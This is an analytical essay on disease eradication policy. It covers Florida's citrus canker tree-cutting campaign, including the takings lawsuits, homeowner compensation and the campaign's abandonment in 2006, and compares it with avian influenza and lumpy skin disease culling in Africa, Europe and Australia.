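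Concealment also matters less where poultry is sparse. Between 2008 and 2010, trained teams searched for H5N1 in 11 African countries, including Nigeria, and found no outbreaks. Mariner and colleagues suggest that these areas had too few birds to keep the virus circulating. In Juba, now the capital of South Sudan, the authorities confirmed the virus in one flock in 2006. Vets then questioned people from about 600 poultry-keeping households, roughly 90 percent of those in the area, and found no sign that it had persisted. Reluctance to report, like that in Nigeria's Kwara State, can sustain an epidemic only where the virus can reach enough other flocks.

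Full cooperation would therefore make the most difference in places such as the Nile valley and Java, where dense household flocks can sustain the virus on their own. In Canada, South Korea and northern Europe, it would shorten outbreaks but not prevent new ones. Culling cannot prevent them either, which is one reason governments have become more interested in vaccination.

European Union law requires authorities to kill the poultry on infected farms, with limited exceptions, and lets them decide whether to cull nearby flocks pre-emptively. When the Netherlands found avian influenza on an egg farm at Lutjegast in October 2026, it ordered about 45,000 birds there killed and set up a ten-kilometre surveillance zone containing 21 businesses, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Bird Flu Outbreak Prompts Planned Cull of 45,000 Animals* (2026). Since 2023, EU rules have also allowed member states to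 vaccinate poultry against the virus. France began vaccinating farmed ducks in October 2023, and its farm outbreaks fell from around 400 in the previous season to ten, although the virus was also less common elsewhere in Europe that winter.

American policy has stayed closer to the traditional method. When federal officials confirm the virus, they have the whole flock killed and pay the owner for the birds. In February 2025 the Department of Agriculture announced up to $100 million for research that included vaccines, but it did not authorise farmers to vaccinate. Exporters of chicken meat feared that vaccination would lead other countries to stop buying from them, since a vaccinated bird can carry the virus without looking ill. The United States had restricted imports of French poultry when France began vaccinating. European rules require vets to inspect and test vaccinated flocks regularly,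 so that detecting hidden infections does not depend on an owner noticing dead birds and deciding to report them.

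## Who bears the loss: compensation and property law

Compensation affects whether an owner reports an infection, lets officials onto the property or hires a lawyer. A government can use it to cover bystanders' losses, but then has to decide what a healthy host is worth and which owners it must pay.

### Homeowners and growers

Commercial growers had a direct reason to accept Florida's canker programme. According to a University of Florida study that Kamprath cites, living with canker would cost growers $134 to $250 an acre each year, depending on the crop. A grower with 500 acres who sacrificed ten of them to a successful campaign would save at least $65,000 a year on the other 490. Homeowners stood to save almost nothing, because blemished fruit is safe to eat. In quarantine areas, they also could not plant another citrus tree for two years.

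Homeowners also valued things no fruit buyer pays for, such as shade and years of care. John Haire, of the *Haire* case, valued his 15-foot grapefruit tree at $5,000 in The Christian Science Monitor's *In Florida, a bitter fight over cutting down orange trees*.

The state offered much less. Homeowners generally got a $100 Wal-Mart card for the first tree on a property, which they could spend on garden goods other than citrus trees. Florida Statutes' *Citrus canker eradication; compensation to homeowners whose trees have been removed* (2001) set a payment of $100 for each further tree, and the legislature later cut this to $55. The state paid only while the legislature provided the money, and under the 2009 text of the statute, any claim not filed by the end of 2007 expired.

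Accounts differ on how much federal money growers received. Kamprath gives $1,989 to $6,503 an acre for lost production, Adams and colleagues give $26 a tree, and a state spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that growers got $55 a tree, or roughly $10,000 an acre. The first two figures probably describe separate payments. If growers could collect both, and had the 180 or so trees an acre that the spokesman's figures imply, they received about $6,700 to $11,200 an acre, or $37 to $62 a tree, which is close to what homeowners got. Growers received larger cheques because they lost more trees. More importantly, growers also stood to gain from the campaign, while homeowners would get only the payment.

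The campaign also harmed some growers. A nursery that lost its entire stock had little left for the campaign to protect, and several such nurseries sued. Their cases established most of the law that homeowners later relied on.

### When the state has to pay

A state's police power is its general authority to regulate for public health, safety and welfare. Under this power, officials can destroy diseased cattle or rotten fish without paying the owner, because such property is dangerous and has no lawful use. Destroying useful property for the public's benefit may be a taking, for which the state owes compensation. A tree that looks healthy but may be infected does not fit easily into either category.

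The leading Florida case is the state Supreme Court's *Corneal v. State Plant Board* (1957), which concerned the slow-moving burrowing nematode. Harry and Gertrude Corneal had 703 citrus trees. Inspectors found the worm's effects on 16, but the state wanted to destroy 197. The court said the state could have destroyed the diseased trees without payment if that had been a practical way to contain the worm. But it had to pay at least the owners' lost profits for the healthy trees, because those would go on bearing fruit for a year or more and posed no immediate threat to the neighbours. The legislature then capped payments at $1,000 an acre, but in 1959 the court ruled that only judges could decide what compensation was due.

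Canker spreads much faster than the nematode, so the state had a stronger argument when it burned more than 281,000 young trees at two nurseries in October 1984. The nurseries had bought buds for grafting from a supplier where inspectors later found a form of canker. Tests on the nurseries' own stock had found no infection. About 50,000 plants from the same greenhouses had already gone to customers, and none developed canker.

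The owners won in *Dept. of Agric. & Consum. Serv. v. Mid-Florida Growers, Inc.* (1988). The Florida Supreme Court held that the state had used its police power properly but still had to pay, because a lawful act can also be a taking. It reasoned that burning healthy trees had benefited the citrus industry and the state's economy rather than prevented a public harm. Chief Justice McDonald dissented. He saw no benefit except the prevention of harm, and he thought the court should judge officials by what they had reason to fear at the time. He had a point about the distinction, since keeping canker out of a grove both benefits the grower and prevents a harm. But his objection does not justify making the nurseries pay for a reasonable mistake that officials made on everyone's behalf.

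*Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services v. Polk* (1990) concerned a nursery where the state had destroyed 510,059 trees, of which ten or fewer had symptoms. The court upheld a trial judge's finding that the state owed nothing for the diseased trees or those within 125 feet of them, but had to pay for the rest. It also ordered the amount reconsidered because the jury had not heard that buyers would have refused trees from a nursery with a bacterial disease. Buyers' fears could lower the compensation even if they were unreasonable, so an owner could prove a taking and still collect very little.

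*Polk* posed a problem for homeowners because the state could argue that if trees within 125 feet were worthless, so were those within 1,900 feet. A Florida appeal court had already held that exposed trees had no market value. At a Florida Supreme Court hearing transcribed by WFSU, the homeowners' lawyer answered that garden trees had a different use from commercial ones and that their value should be measured differently. The court never resolved the question. *Haire* left any payment above the statutory minimum to later lawsuits. A year later, in *Patchen*, the court held that the legislature had already given homeowners a right to the minimum, so they did not have to prove a taking to receive it.

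Homeowners who could not save their trees could still sue for more money. When a Mr. Rich complained that a $100 voucher was far too little, the Florida District Court of Appeal (2005) upheld the order to destroy his trees but left him free to sue separately for compensation.

The clearest ruling for homeowners came in *Department of Agriculture & Consumer Services v. Borgoff* (2010), from Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal. The same court had upheld the programme in 2003 because protecting the citrus industry served the public welfare. In *Borgoff*, it cited that purpose as a reason to make the state pay. If crews had cut down healthy trees to help an industry, the state could hardly call the trees a nuisance with no value. The court called the statutory payment an "opening bid" and approved valuing the trees by their replacement cost rather than by the fall in the price of the house.

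The trial judge in *Borgoff* had also heard expert testimony that no sound study showed that healthy trees within 1,900 feet would necessarily develop canker. The appeal court accepted the judge's view of the evidence, just as the Florida Supreme Court had accepted the legislature's in *Haire*. So the state could use its scientists' evidence to justify cutting the trees, then fail to convince a judge that the trees were worthless when it relied on similar evidence.

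### The case for token payment

Kamprath argued in 2005 that Florida should pay homeowners a token sum or nothing. He traced the rule in *Corneal*, that destruction without payment requires "actual necessity", to a 1904 treatise by the legal scholar Ernst Freund. Kamprath checked the five cases Freund cited and found that none supported the rule. In one, officials had offered a dollar a head for diseased cows. He concluded that Freund was describing the law as Freund wanted it to be.

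Kamprath preferred two decisions of the United States Supreme Court. In *Bowditch v. Boston* (1880), the owner of goods in a building that firefighters had demolished to stop a fire received no compensation. *Miller v. Schoene* (1928) is closer to the canker cases. Under a Virginia law, the state had ordered the destruction of red cedars near apple orchards because the cedars carried a fungus that damaged apple trees. The owners could recover the expense of removing the cedars but not their value. The justices unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that the state had to sacrifice one kind of property or the other and could save the more valuable one.

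He is persuasive about Freund, but a state court need not abandon a rule it has applied for half a century because a footnote in 1904 was weak. Florida's constitution requires "full compensation" for a taking, and the Florida Supreme Court had held in *Mid-Florida Growers* that owners could rely on this provision without any statute. *Miller* shows at most that the federal constitution allowed Florida to pay less. In *Borgoff* the appeal court followed *Corneal* and did not discuss *Miller*.

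The comparison with a fire also depends on whether the property would have been lost anyway. Kamprath assumed that every exposed tree would eventually catch canker. That may be nearly right for an uncontrolled outbreak, but Haire's ten trees stood inside a condemned area, were not cut down, and were still free of canker in 2008. Even an infected garden tree can keep giving shade and edible fruit for years, whereas a building in the path of a fire will soon be worth nothing.

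### The homeowners' class actions

Homeowners in five counties brought class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. Together they sought payment for more than 577,000 trees. The first verdict came in Broward County in May 2008, more than two years after the programme ended. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*, the homeowners asked for $280 for a healthy six-foot tree and up to $930 for a ten-foot one, while the state said the trees were worth nothing. Some jurors agreed with the state because they thought the trees would have caught canker anyway. Others wanted full payment because the trees had been healthy when crews cut them down. The jury compromised on $86 a tree.

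| County | Year of verdict | Trees | Award per tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broward | 2008 | 133,720 | $86 | $11.5 million |
| Palm Beach | 2011 | 66,493 | $210 | $14.0 million |
| Lee | 2014 | Not reported | Not reported | $9.8 million |
| Orange | 2014 | About 60,000 | $344 | $20.7 million |

The 2011 verdict comes from CVN's *In Re*, a trial record that does not name the county, but the date and amount fit the Palm Beach case. The Lee figure is from Claims Journal's *Florida Homeowners Awarded $20M for Cutting Down Healthy Trees*, and the Orange total is from Bangor Daily News' *Jury awards Florida homeowners millions for uprooted citrus trees* (2014).

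In Broward the state could subtract the $7.2 million it had already paid in cards and cheques. That left $4.3 million, or about $74 for each of the 58,225 owners, before interest raised the judgment to $8 million.

The homeowners won judgments but still could not collect the money. In 2012 the Fourth District Court of Appeal ruled that they first had to ask the legislature to appropriate it, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Homeowners lose round against Florida in citrus canker fight*. The ruling held up $19.2 million for Palm Beach and $8 million for Broward. Payment now required the agreement of the legislature and the governor, who had to weigh an old debt against the rest of the budget.

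By April 2017 the judgments in the four counties came to about $100 million, including lawyers' fees. WGCU's *State May Pay Millions To Homeowners For Lost Citrus Trees* reported that Republicans in the state House wanted to settle three of the cases for $66 million. Adam Putnam, the agriculture commissioner, wanted to wait for the Florida Supreme Court to rule, complaining that the courts had awarded "wildly different amounts". His office had spent at least $3.17 million on private lawyers since 2011. The legislature approved more than $37 million for Broward and Lee that year, but Governor Rick Scott vetoed it. In 2018 he accepted a budget with more than $52 million for Broward and Palm Beach, according to WGCU's *Thousands Of Florida Homeowners Will Be Paid For Lost Trees*.

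The Orange County homeowners did better. Schneider reported in *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed* that about 18,000 of them would share more than $42 million, sixteen years after their legal battle began. Fees and interest had raised the jury's award of $344 a tree to about $700. The Miami-Dade case was still open in April 2017 and had the potential to double the statewide total. The later reports on the other counties do not mention its outcome.

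Some plaintiffs also wanted to stop the programme. Kamprath describes the compensation suits as an attempt to make it too expensive for the state to run. The verdicts came too late for that, and the plan might not have worked anyway. Paying the Orange County price of $344 for each of the 577,000 trees would have cost about $198 million. A growers' association estimated that living with canker would cost its industry $342 million a year, so the payments would have equalled about seven months of that loss. Even the $750 to $1,250 a tree that the homeowners' lawyers were hoping for in 2004 would have equalled less than two and a half years of it. The association had an interest in a high estimate, and paying would have been worthwhile only if eradication succeeded. But if growers believed their own figures, they could have afforded a levy to pay the homeowners properly.

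### How much to pay

Paying owners too much can make them careless, but paying too little encourages them to hide infections, as happened in Egypt when the government culled household flocks without compensation. Suppose a flock worth $1,000 catches bird flu. An owner who hides the infection has an even chance of escaping detection and selling the birds for $800. If officials find out, they kill the flock and pay $450, the same compensation they pay owners who report. Hiding the infection is then worth $625 on average (half of $800 plus half of $450), while reporting it is worth $450. Reporting is the better choice only if compensation is above $800.

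Now suppose that netting and disinfectant cost $25 a year and reduce the yearly chance of infection from 10 percent to 5 percent. They are worth buying only for an owner who would lose more than $500 in an outbreak. With compensation above $800, the owner would lose less than $200 and would have no financial reason to buy them. No single rate of compensation produces both honest reports and sensible precautions.

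One solution is to pay only owners who report promptly. Hiding the flock is then worth $400 on average, because an owner who is caught gets nothing. Compensation of $450 makes reporting the better choice, and the owner would still lose $550 in an outbreak, so precautions are worthwhile. This works only if officials have a good chance of finding hidden flocks. If they find one in five, hiding is worth $640, and any payment above that is too high to encourage precautions. Officials could add a fine for concealment or make part of the payment depend on hygiene. They would also have to decide how to treat an owner who reported late because the disease was hard to recognise.

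Britain's payments in 2001 did more to prevent concealment than to reward early reporting. The law valued an infected animal at its worth just before infection, so farmers did not have to fear a low price for sick stock. But a farmer who waited got the same price per animal as one who called a vet immediately.

The payments also rose quickly. According to the National Audit Office, the average valuation for cattle rose from about £500 in the first four weeks to a peak of about £1,500 in May. The average for sheep rose from £100 to £300 by July. With the markets closed, valuers had no current prices to use, and they expected a shortage to raise prices. Farmers could choose their own valuer from a local list, and the valuer's fee was 1 percent of the valuation, up to £1,500 a day. Compensation for the slaughtered animals eventually came to £1,158 million.

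In March the ministry tried to speed things up with standard rates, set within the top quarter of pre-outbreak prices. It expected at least 70 percent of farmers to accept them, but only 4 percent did. A farmer could take the standard rate for poor animals and ask for a valuation of the good ones, so the rates became a minimum. Florida's $55 a tree had the same weakness once homeowners could go to court for more. An optional fixed price mainly attracts people whose property is worth less, and everyone else tries to get more.

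The welfare slaughter was the clearest British example of a payment changing behaviour for the worse. It probably paid farmers more than an open market would have. Farmers registered more than a million animals in the first two weeks, and by early April officials were noting that the payments gave farmers a reason to let their livestock become welfare problems. Some animals in real distress waited up to six weeks for slaughter, and others died first. About 130,000 farms under movement restrictions were not entitled to any payment, although their owners had to keep feeding animals they could not sell. Some owners ended up worse off than neighbours whose herds the ministry had slaughtered.

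The National Audit Office found poor hygiene on some farms but did not blame it on generous compensation. The British evidence is therefore stronger about how payments affect claims than about how they affect precautions.

Compensation carries much less risk of making bystanders careless. A Miami homeowner could do little to keep windblown bacteria out of the garden, had no infection to report and could not easily hide a grapefruit tree. Paying such an owner the full replacement cost would have had little downside beyond the expense. But the payment would have had to arrive with the crew to make the owner more willing to let them in, and Broward's homeowners waited at least twelve years for theirs.

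## Why Florida gave up eradication in 2006

On 10 January 2006 the US Department of Agriculture told Florida that it would no longer pay for cutting down trees to eradicate canker. Less than four months earlier it had added $53.75 million to the campaign, bringing its total spending to more than $378.6 million, according to USDA's *Johanns Announces an Additional $53.75 Million to Eradicate Citrus Canker* (2005). In May Florida's legislature repealed the 1,900-foot rule. Officials blamed two years of hurricanes for the end of the campaign. Growers also blamed the homeowners' lawsuits, while some homeowners thought the growers had ended the campaign to save their own trees.

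### What a delay costs

Suppose that an infected area doubles every d months when crews are not cutting. After a halt of h months, an area that began at A₀ has grown to

A = A₀ × 2^(h/d)

so a halt that lasts twice as long does more than twice the damage.

Canker occupied about 14 square miles of Miami when inspectors found it in 1995. By January 2006 the quarantine in southeast Florida covered about 1,496 square miles, according to the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012). If growth between those figures was steady, the area doubled every 18 months. At that rate, it would have doubled during each of the two 18-month court halts between 2000 and 2004, for a fourfold increase over the two.

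Quarantined area is a poor measure of infected area. In Palm Bay, three infected trees led to a quarantine of 2.3 square miles in 2005. The growth was also uneven. The National Research Council reports that the quarantine covered 361 square miles before the 1998 moratorium and 500 after it. From 1995 to early 1998 the area doubled about every six months, and at that pace an 18-month halt would make it eight times larger. From 2000 to 2006 it doubled about every four years, so the same halt would add only about 30 percent. Some of the increase around 2000 came from the 1,900-foot rule, which required a wider quarantine. These figures therefore cannot be used to measure how much harm the halts did.

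The formula also explains how crews who were shrinking the area before a halt could fail to keep up with its growth afterward. With a doubling time of 18 months, the area grows by about 4 percent a month. Crews facing 500 square miles would have to clear about 20 a month to keep the area from growing. After an 18-month halt, they would face 1,000 square miles and have to clear about 40 a month.

### Staffing and court orders

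According to the National Research Council, the campaign was understaffed from the start and quickly used up its resources while the quarantine expanded. Spending rose from $10 million in 1996 to $50 million in 1999 and $145 million in 2000, so most of the money came after canker had spread well beyond Miami. By the campaign's sixth year, about 1,400 people were searching for canker, according to Florida Trend, but court orders kept them away from healthy garden trees for much of the next three years.

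State staff tried to measure the effect of those court orders. A 2005 abstract by Gottwald, Dixon and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the International Citrus Canker and Huanglongbing Research Workshop* compares the area within 1,900 feet of infected trees in Palm Beach County in July 2000 and July 2004, and reports a "dramatic increase". The comparison ends just before the 2004 hurricanes, so they cannot have caused the increase. But the abstract gives no figures, and the programme staff who wrote it had no similar county without court orders to compare with Palm Beach. The state had also suspended its routine surveys during the halts, so nobody recorded how canker spread at the time.

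At the same workshop the economists Marisa Zansler, Thomas Spreen and Ronald Muraro estimated that uninterrupted cutting would have reduced the campaign's discounted cost from $367 million to $200 million. They assumed that crews would have finished by the end of 2000, as state officials had predicted. But all three also worked on the University of Florida study that put the finish at the end of 2005. If crews had finished by the end of 2000, there would have been no canker for the hurricanes to spread. On the 2005 estimate, they would still have been cutting when each hurricane arrived, although with fewer infected trees left. The premature declaration of 1994 is a reason to doubt the earlier date.

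The state might have avoided some of the delay, even without winning in court, by doing more to persuade owners. The National Research Council lists poor public relations among the causes of failure, especially in "ethnic residential areas". In 2004 and 2005 the state put more effort into explaining the campaign and asking owners for consent. Its staff reported that most owners then agreed, which let crews clear a whole neighbourhood in one visit.

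### The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005

Four hurricanes struck Florida in August and September 2004. That October, inspectors found 11,000 trees infected with canker in one orange grove in Charlotte County. The infection was recent, and they attributed its extent to Hurricane Charley. In the year after the storms, inspectors found canker up to four times as often as before. Crews now had to destroy about 80,000 acres of commercial groves. They removed 120,000 trees a week, but 32,000 acres were still standing when Hurricane Wilma crossed the state in October 2005.

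Officials could not wait for symptoms to appear, so they had to predict where Wilma had carried the bacteria. After the 2004 storms, Michael Irey and Tim Gottwald had developed a model that used wind speed, wind direction and rainfall to estimate the direction of spread from each known infection. For Wilma, they added an estimate of distance based on what had happened in 2004, as they explain in *Post-hurricane Analysis of Citrus Canker II* (2007). They assumed that infections thinned out with distance following an inverse power law, which allows for occasional very long jumps. They then calculated how much land crews would have to clear under the 1,900-foot rule and under other cutting distances.

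Federal and state officials expected to have to destroy another 168,000 to 220,000 acres, up to a quarter of Florida's commercial citrus. This forecast was uncertain, partly because weather stations were scarce in the citrus districts, but later surveys gave little reason for more optimism. By August 2006 about 75 percent of commercial groves were within five miles of a known infection, according to the Federal Register's *Citrus Canker; Quarantine of the State of Florida* (2006). Most of those groves may have been uninfected, but a hurricane could easily carry canker five miles.

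The groves destroyed during the campaign had about 130 trees per acre, so 120,000 trees a week amounted to roughly 930 acres. At that rate, clearing the additional acreage would have taken three and a half to four and a half years, with a hurricane season every year.

State officials put the cost of eradication at $1.7 billion, more than three times what the campaign had spent in a decade. Compensation may account for most of that estimate. Growers had been paid up to $9,000 an acre, and payments at that rate would have totaled between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. The University of Florida had put the long-run cost of living with canker at about $2.5 billion, so eradication needed roughly a two-in-three chance of success to be worth the money. Probably no one could have promised those odds after two bad hurricane seasons in a row.

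Two weeks after Wilma, Gottwald distinguished between the point at which eradication becomes biologically impossible and the point at which the industry or politicians will no longer accept its cost. Florida had clearly passed the second point but perhaps not the first, since a state willing to destroy enough citrus could presumably still have eliminated the disease.

### The growers change their minds

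Commercial growers had supported the 1,900-foot rule through years of lawsuits. Over the whole campaign, they lost 11.3 million trees in groves and 4.3 million in nurseries, while homeowners lost about 851,000. But before the 2004 hurricanes, canker was mainly in southern Florida, where most of the affected owners were homeowners. Growers with large groves farther north could expect the campaign to protect them with little loss of their own.

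That changed in December 2005, when federal officials told industry leaders how many acres they might lose because of Wilma. The officials also said the government could not commit the money to compensate them, according to Christensen's *Citrus industry felt the squeeze* (2006). Some influential growers pressed to end the campaign, while others whose groves were still free of canker wanted to continue. A lawyer for several grove owners said that both the state and federal agriculture departments had come under "tremendous pressure". Two Polk County growers sued the state that month, disputing its right to destroy property without compensation, AP reported in *1,900-feet canker rule under review by state* (2006). Homeowners had been making much the same argument for five years.

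Marty McKenna, president of Florida Citrus Mutual, the state's largest growers' organisation, said that after Wilma the programme was "more of a threat to the industry than canker" (Long, Caputo and Driscoll, *Storms spread disease too far, state concludes*, 2006). His objection was self-interested but also reasonable, because the programme was meant to protect the industry.

The loss of compensation may have mattered as much as the acreage. *Hurricanes and Invasive Species* (Acquaye, Alston and colleagues, 2006) simulated the market for Florida oranges after a severe canker outbreak. Eradication made growers as a group $157 million a year better off, because destroying trees made oranges scarcer and raised their price. It cost consumers $168 million and taxpayers $12 million. But the gains went mainly to growers who still had fruit to sell, and the model assumed that the others were paid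 $9,646 an acre. Without that payment, a grower whose whole grove lay inside the circle would lose the trees and, like a Miami homeowner, gain nothing from the higher price.

By 9 January the state had stopped cutting trees that were merely near an infected one. This spared 26,000 acres of groves and about 416,000 garden trees, according to Long's *Tree cutting slowed as canker policy is reviewed* (2006). A state spokeswoman explained that the policy might be about to change and said, "I'd hate to be the guy who loses my grove today." Homeowners had needed court orders to get a similar pause.

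Christensen concludes that the industry, not the hurricanes, ended the programme. The timing partly supports this, because the campaign survived years of opposition from homeowners but collapsed within weeks of the growers turning against it. But the growers turned against it because of what the hurricanes had done, and federal scientists used the same forecasts when they judged eradication infeasible. The growers' opposition probably made the decision easier and faster. It is unclear whether the campaign could have continued with their support, because the federal money was running out.

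### Whether the lawsuits let canker escape

Growers commonly said the state had been close to success when the courts intervened. Nat Roberts, who managed a grove that had lost 140 acres, told Long and his co-authors that eradication had been only weeks away. Adams and colleagues argue that the court halts left infected garden trees standing, and that the 2004 hurricanes then blew canker from those trees into the groves. Broward County's lawyer, Andrew Meyers, called it "disingenuous and blatantly false" to blame legal delays and hurricanes, and accused the state of poor science and incompetence.

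The state's records partly support the growers. In southwest Florida, where crews dealt mainly with commercial groves, officials lifted a 30-square-mile quarantine in November 2002 and a 24.5-square-mile one in October 2003. In De Soto County, farther north, they reduced another from 62 square miles to 16 in February 2004. Cutting seemed to be working in these places until the hurricanes. It was also much easier there, because one owner's consent could cover hundreds of acres.

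The same records show that canker had spread beyond southeast Florida before the Broward injunction of November 2000. Inspectors found it in the southwest, in a grove near Immokalee in June 1998 and in another in Hendry County in February 1999. The 1998 moratorium may have contributed to the Hendry County outbreak, but it had begun only about three months before the Immokalee find, and canker takes roughly that long to become easy to see. In De Soto County in 2001, officials suspected that contaminated equipment or workers had brought the disease.

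At least one source of infection was a neglected commercial grapefruit grove that had nothing to do with homeowners. When inspectors found it in Hillsborough County, near Tampa, most of its trees had canker spots more than two years old. Inspectors had last found that strain in neighbouring Manatee County in 1999, so it had probably not come from the Miami outbreak.

After the courts stopped interfering, the backlog of garden trees also grew from about 170,000 after the *Haire* decision to 416,000 in January 2006. The hurricanes probably caused most of the increase.

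A hurricane causes more new infections when there are more infected trees in its path, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the failure to the lawsuits. If, hypothetically, court halts doubled the number of infected trees and a hurricane then multiplied that number by ten, the total would be 20 times the original, compared with ten times without the halts. The lawsuits did not defeat the campaign by themselves, since in June 2004 economists still expected crews to finish by January 2008. The hurricanes might have defeated it without the lawsuits, but that depends on how many infected trees uninterrupted cutting would have left by August 2004, which nobody knows.

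### Australia's campaigns

Australia has eradicated canker more than once by destroying healthy trees. In June 2004 officials confirmed the disease in a commercial orchard near Emerald, in Queensland, and over the following year they found it in two more. IPPC's *Update on citrus canker eradication program in Emerald, Queensland* (2008) reports that the authorities had destroyed about 495,000 commercial trees and 4,000 residential ones by the end of 2005. They also removed native citrus around the orchards and the town, and waited 18 months before letting growers replant. Residents had to wait longer, because the Queensland Government (2007) expected to allow replanting in gardens only after it had declared canker eradicated. The declaration came in January 2009, in IPPC's *Eradication of citrus canker from Australia* (2009).

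The quarantine covered about 3,000 square kilometres (1,160 square miles), comparable to the one in southeast Florida, but the owners were very different. The Emerald campaign destroyed more than 120 commercial trees for every garden tree, and the growers wanted a larger cull than the government did. In October 2004 the owners of the second infected orchard persuaded the area's other commercial growers to offer all their trees for destruction. The growers hoped to protect the rest of the Australian industry and return to production quickly. The government preferred a version of Florida's rule and adopted the growers' plan only after finding more infections. By the growers' account, the delay set them back 15 months and raised the bill from A$16 million to A$35.9 million.

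The Emerald growers had strong commercial reasons to want a quick end. The Parliament of Australia's *Impact of citrus canker on the Australian citrus industry* (2004) reports that other Australian states banned all Queensland citrus for three or four weeks at the height of the 2004 season. Even so, the growers resented how officials treated them, and said they had heard that growers elsewhere would not report canker if they found it.

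Canker returned in April 2018, first at a plant wholesaler in the Northern Territory and then on three properties in Western Australia. Northern Territory authorities removed 6,192 host plants from nurseries and other properties across Darwin and Katherine after finding only 32 positive samples, according to Farm Biosecurity, an Australian information service for farmers. Western Australia destroyed more than 1,500. In April 2021 the officials overseeing the campaign agreed that the country was free of canker again.

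These campaigns show that destroying healthy trees can eradicate canker, but not that Florida could have done it. Far fewer people in Australia lost garden trees, and the 2018 outbreak was small. In Miami, canker had probably been spreading for two or three years before anyone noticed it.

### Living with canker

Florida replaced the eradication campaign with the Citrus Health Response Program, which sets minimum standards for inspecting groves and managing disease. From 1 August 2006 the federal government quarantined the whole state. Growers could no longer ship fruit to other citrus-producing states, such as California and Texas, and had to label their boxes with this restriction. Crews working in groves still had to disinfect their vehicles and equipment, but landscapers working in gardens did not. Federal rules no longer required yearly inspections of garden trees or the destruction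 of infected trees within 45 days. Homeowners could keep their trees but needed a permit to send the fruit out of the state.

The National Research Council reported in 2010 that the federal government had recently lifted the quarantine on fresh fruit, after researchers found that commercial fruit was not an important means of spreading canker. But the Florida agriculture department's 2012 report still listed the ban on shipments to citrus-producing states.

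Growers manage the disease mainly with copper sprays, windbreaks and disinfection. Researchers quoted in the University of Florida's *UF researchers hopeful canker can be managed* (2006) said these methods had been somewhat successful in Brazil. Results vary with the weather. Based on a three-year trial on lemons in Tucumán, Argentina, growers who sprayed copper six times a season could expect about 97 percent of their fruit to be canker-free in dry years and 75 percent in years of average rainfall. In an orange orchard in Paraná, Brazil, monthly copper sprays roughly doubled the yield in one season but made no clear difference in the next, and windbreaks had no detectable effect.

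Before the campaign ended, the University of Florida estimated that endemic canker would cost producers $169.2 million a year in extra sprays and fruit handling and $84.9 million in lost sales. The campaign cost $44 million a year at the time. About 90 percent of Florida's citrus becomes juice, so blemishes matter less to most growers than to those who sell fresh fruit. But canker also makes fruit drop early.

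Citrus greening, a bacterial disease that insects called psyllids carry from tree to tree, has since become a greater worry than canker. Inspectors found it in Florida in 2005, while crews were still cutting down trees to stop canker. In The Packer's *Facing the changes in Florida citrus*, Spreen says officials and the industry "shot all their bullets" at canker and then faced "a much bigger threat" in greening. The National Research Council thinks acting against the psyllid when it first appeared in 1998 might have slowed greening, though similar efforts elsewhere had not worked well. Greening makes the canker campaign look less worthwhile in hindsight, because many of the groves the campaign was meant to save would have faced a more destructive disease anyway.

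## When resistance changes policy and when it does not

If resistance forced governments to live with a disease, they should have done so where opposition was most bitter. Four more campaigns help to test this. Farmers in France and Cyprus blocked roads and farms, but their governments kept killing whole herds and seem to have brought the disease under control. Opponents in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) and in Apulia, in southern Italy, interrupted the campaigns for longer, and both places still have the disease.

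### Lumpy skin disease in France

Lumpy skin disease is a viral disease of cattle spread by biting flies. It causes fever and skin nodules and kills about one infected animal in ten. France found its first case in Savoie on 29 June 2025. By mid-January 2026 the country had recorded 117 outbreaks on 82 farms and killed 3,500 cattle, according to *Les apports de la science pour lutter contre la dermatose nodulaire contagieuse* (Leseul and de La Provôté, 2026), a report for the French parliament's science office.

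European Union law required the authorities to kill every animal in an infected herd. Two farmers' unions, the Coordination rurale and the Confédération paysanne, wanted vets to kill only the sick cattle, quarantine the others and vaccinate far more widely. The largest union, the FNSEA, supported the official policy. In December 2025 protesters surrounded a farm at Les Bordes-sur-Arize, near the Pyrenees, to protect its herd of about 200 cattle. Police drove them back with tear gas, and vets killed the herd.

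Officials rejected selective killing partly because so many infected cattle look well. An animal can carry the virus for 28 days before showing signs, and 40 to 50 percent of infected animals never show any, according to *Crise de la dermatose nodulaire contagieuse* (2026), an inquiry by the French Senate. If the share is half, a herd with ten visibly sick cows has, on average, ten more infected cows that will never look sick, plus any that haven't shown signs yet.

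A vet could watch a quarantined herd for a month and still not know whether it was free of infection. The genetic test works on skin nodules, or on blood while the animal has a fever, so it misses infected cattle that show no signs. The antibody test detects only half of vaccinated animals and cannot distinguish vaccination from infection.

Trade was the other obstacle. Vaccinating all 16.4 million French cattle would have cost about €346 million, or €21 a head, but France would also have lost its disease-free status, which the agriculture ministry estimated would cost the industry €5 billion to €10 billion a year. France could not apply to recover that status until 14 months after it stopped vaccinating. The ministry was defending its own policy, and its estimate may be too pessimistic, because Italy, Spain and Switzerland had already agreed to take cattle from some of the zones where France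 was vaccinating. But 62 percent of the live cattle France exports go to Italy, so even a short interruption was serious.

The critics had a good source. In 2016, during an epidemic in the Balkans, the European Food Safety Authority modelled the spread of the disease between farms and found that vaccination reduced it more than any policy of killing herds. If 95 percent of farms vaccinated and the vaccine protected three-quarters of the animals, killing only the sick cattle was about as likely to eradicate the disease as killing whole herds. With no vaccination, or with a vaccine that protected only 40 percent of animals, killing whole herds worked better.

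This supports selective killing where the vaccine has already taken effect, but much less where the first case has just appeared. In southwestern France, vets vaccinated 92 percent of about 700,000 cattle in under six weeks, and each animal needed between 15 days and a month after vaccination to develop protection. The French Senate endorsed whole-herd killing but wanted more research on whether to relax it in districts that were already immune. It seems right to focus the debate on those districts.

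Meanwhile, the disease advanced in infected herds when culling was delayed. In one herd in the Jura, 60 percent of the cattle had lesions when vets killed them eight days after the first positive test. In a herd in the Pyrénées-Orientales, 80 percent had lesions after a slightly longer wait.

The government did make concessions. In December it extended vaccination across the southwest, and on the 19th it announced a €22 million fund for uninfected farms hurt by the restrictions. The protests probably influenced both decisions. However, Leseul and de La Provôté attribute the wider vaccination in Occitanie, the region that includes Les Bordes-sur-Arize, to four separate outbreaks found there in less than a week, which would have been reason enough even without the protests.

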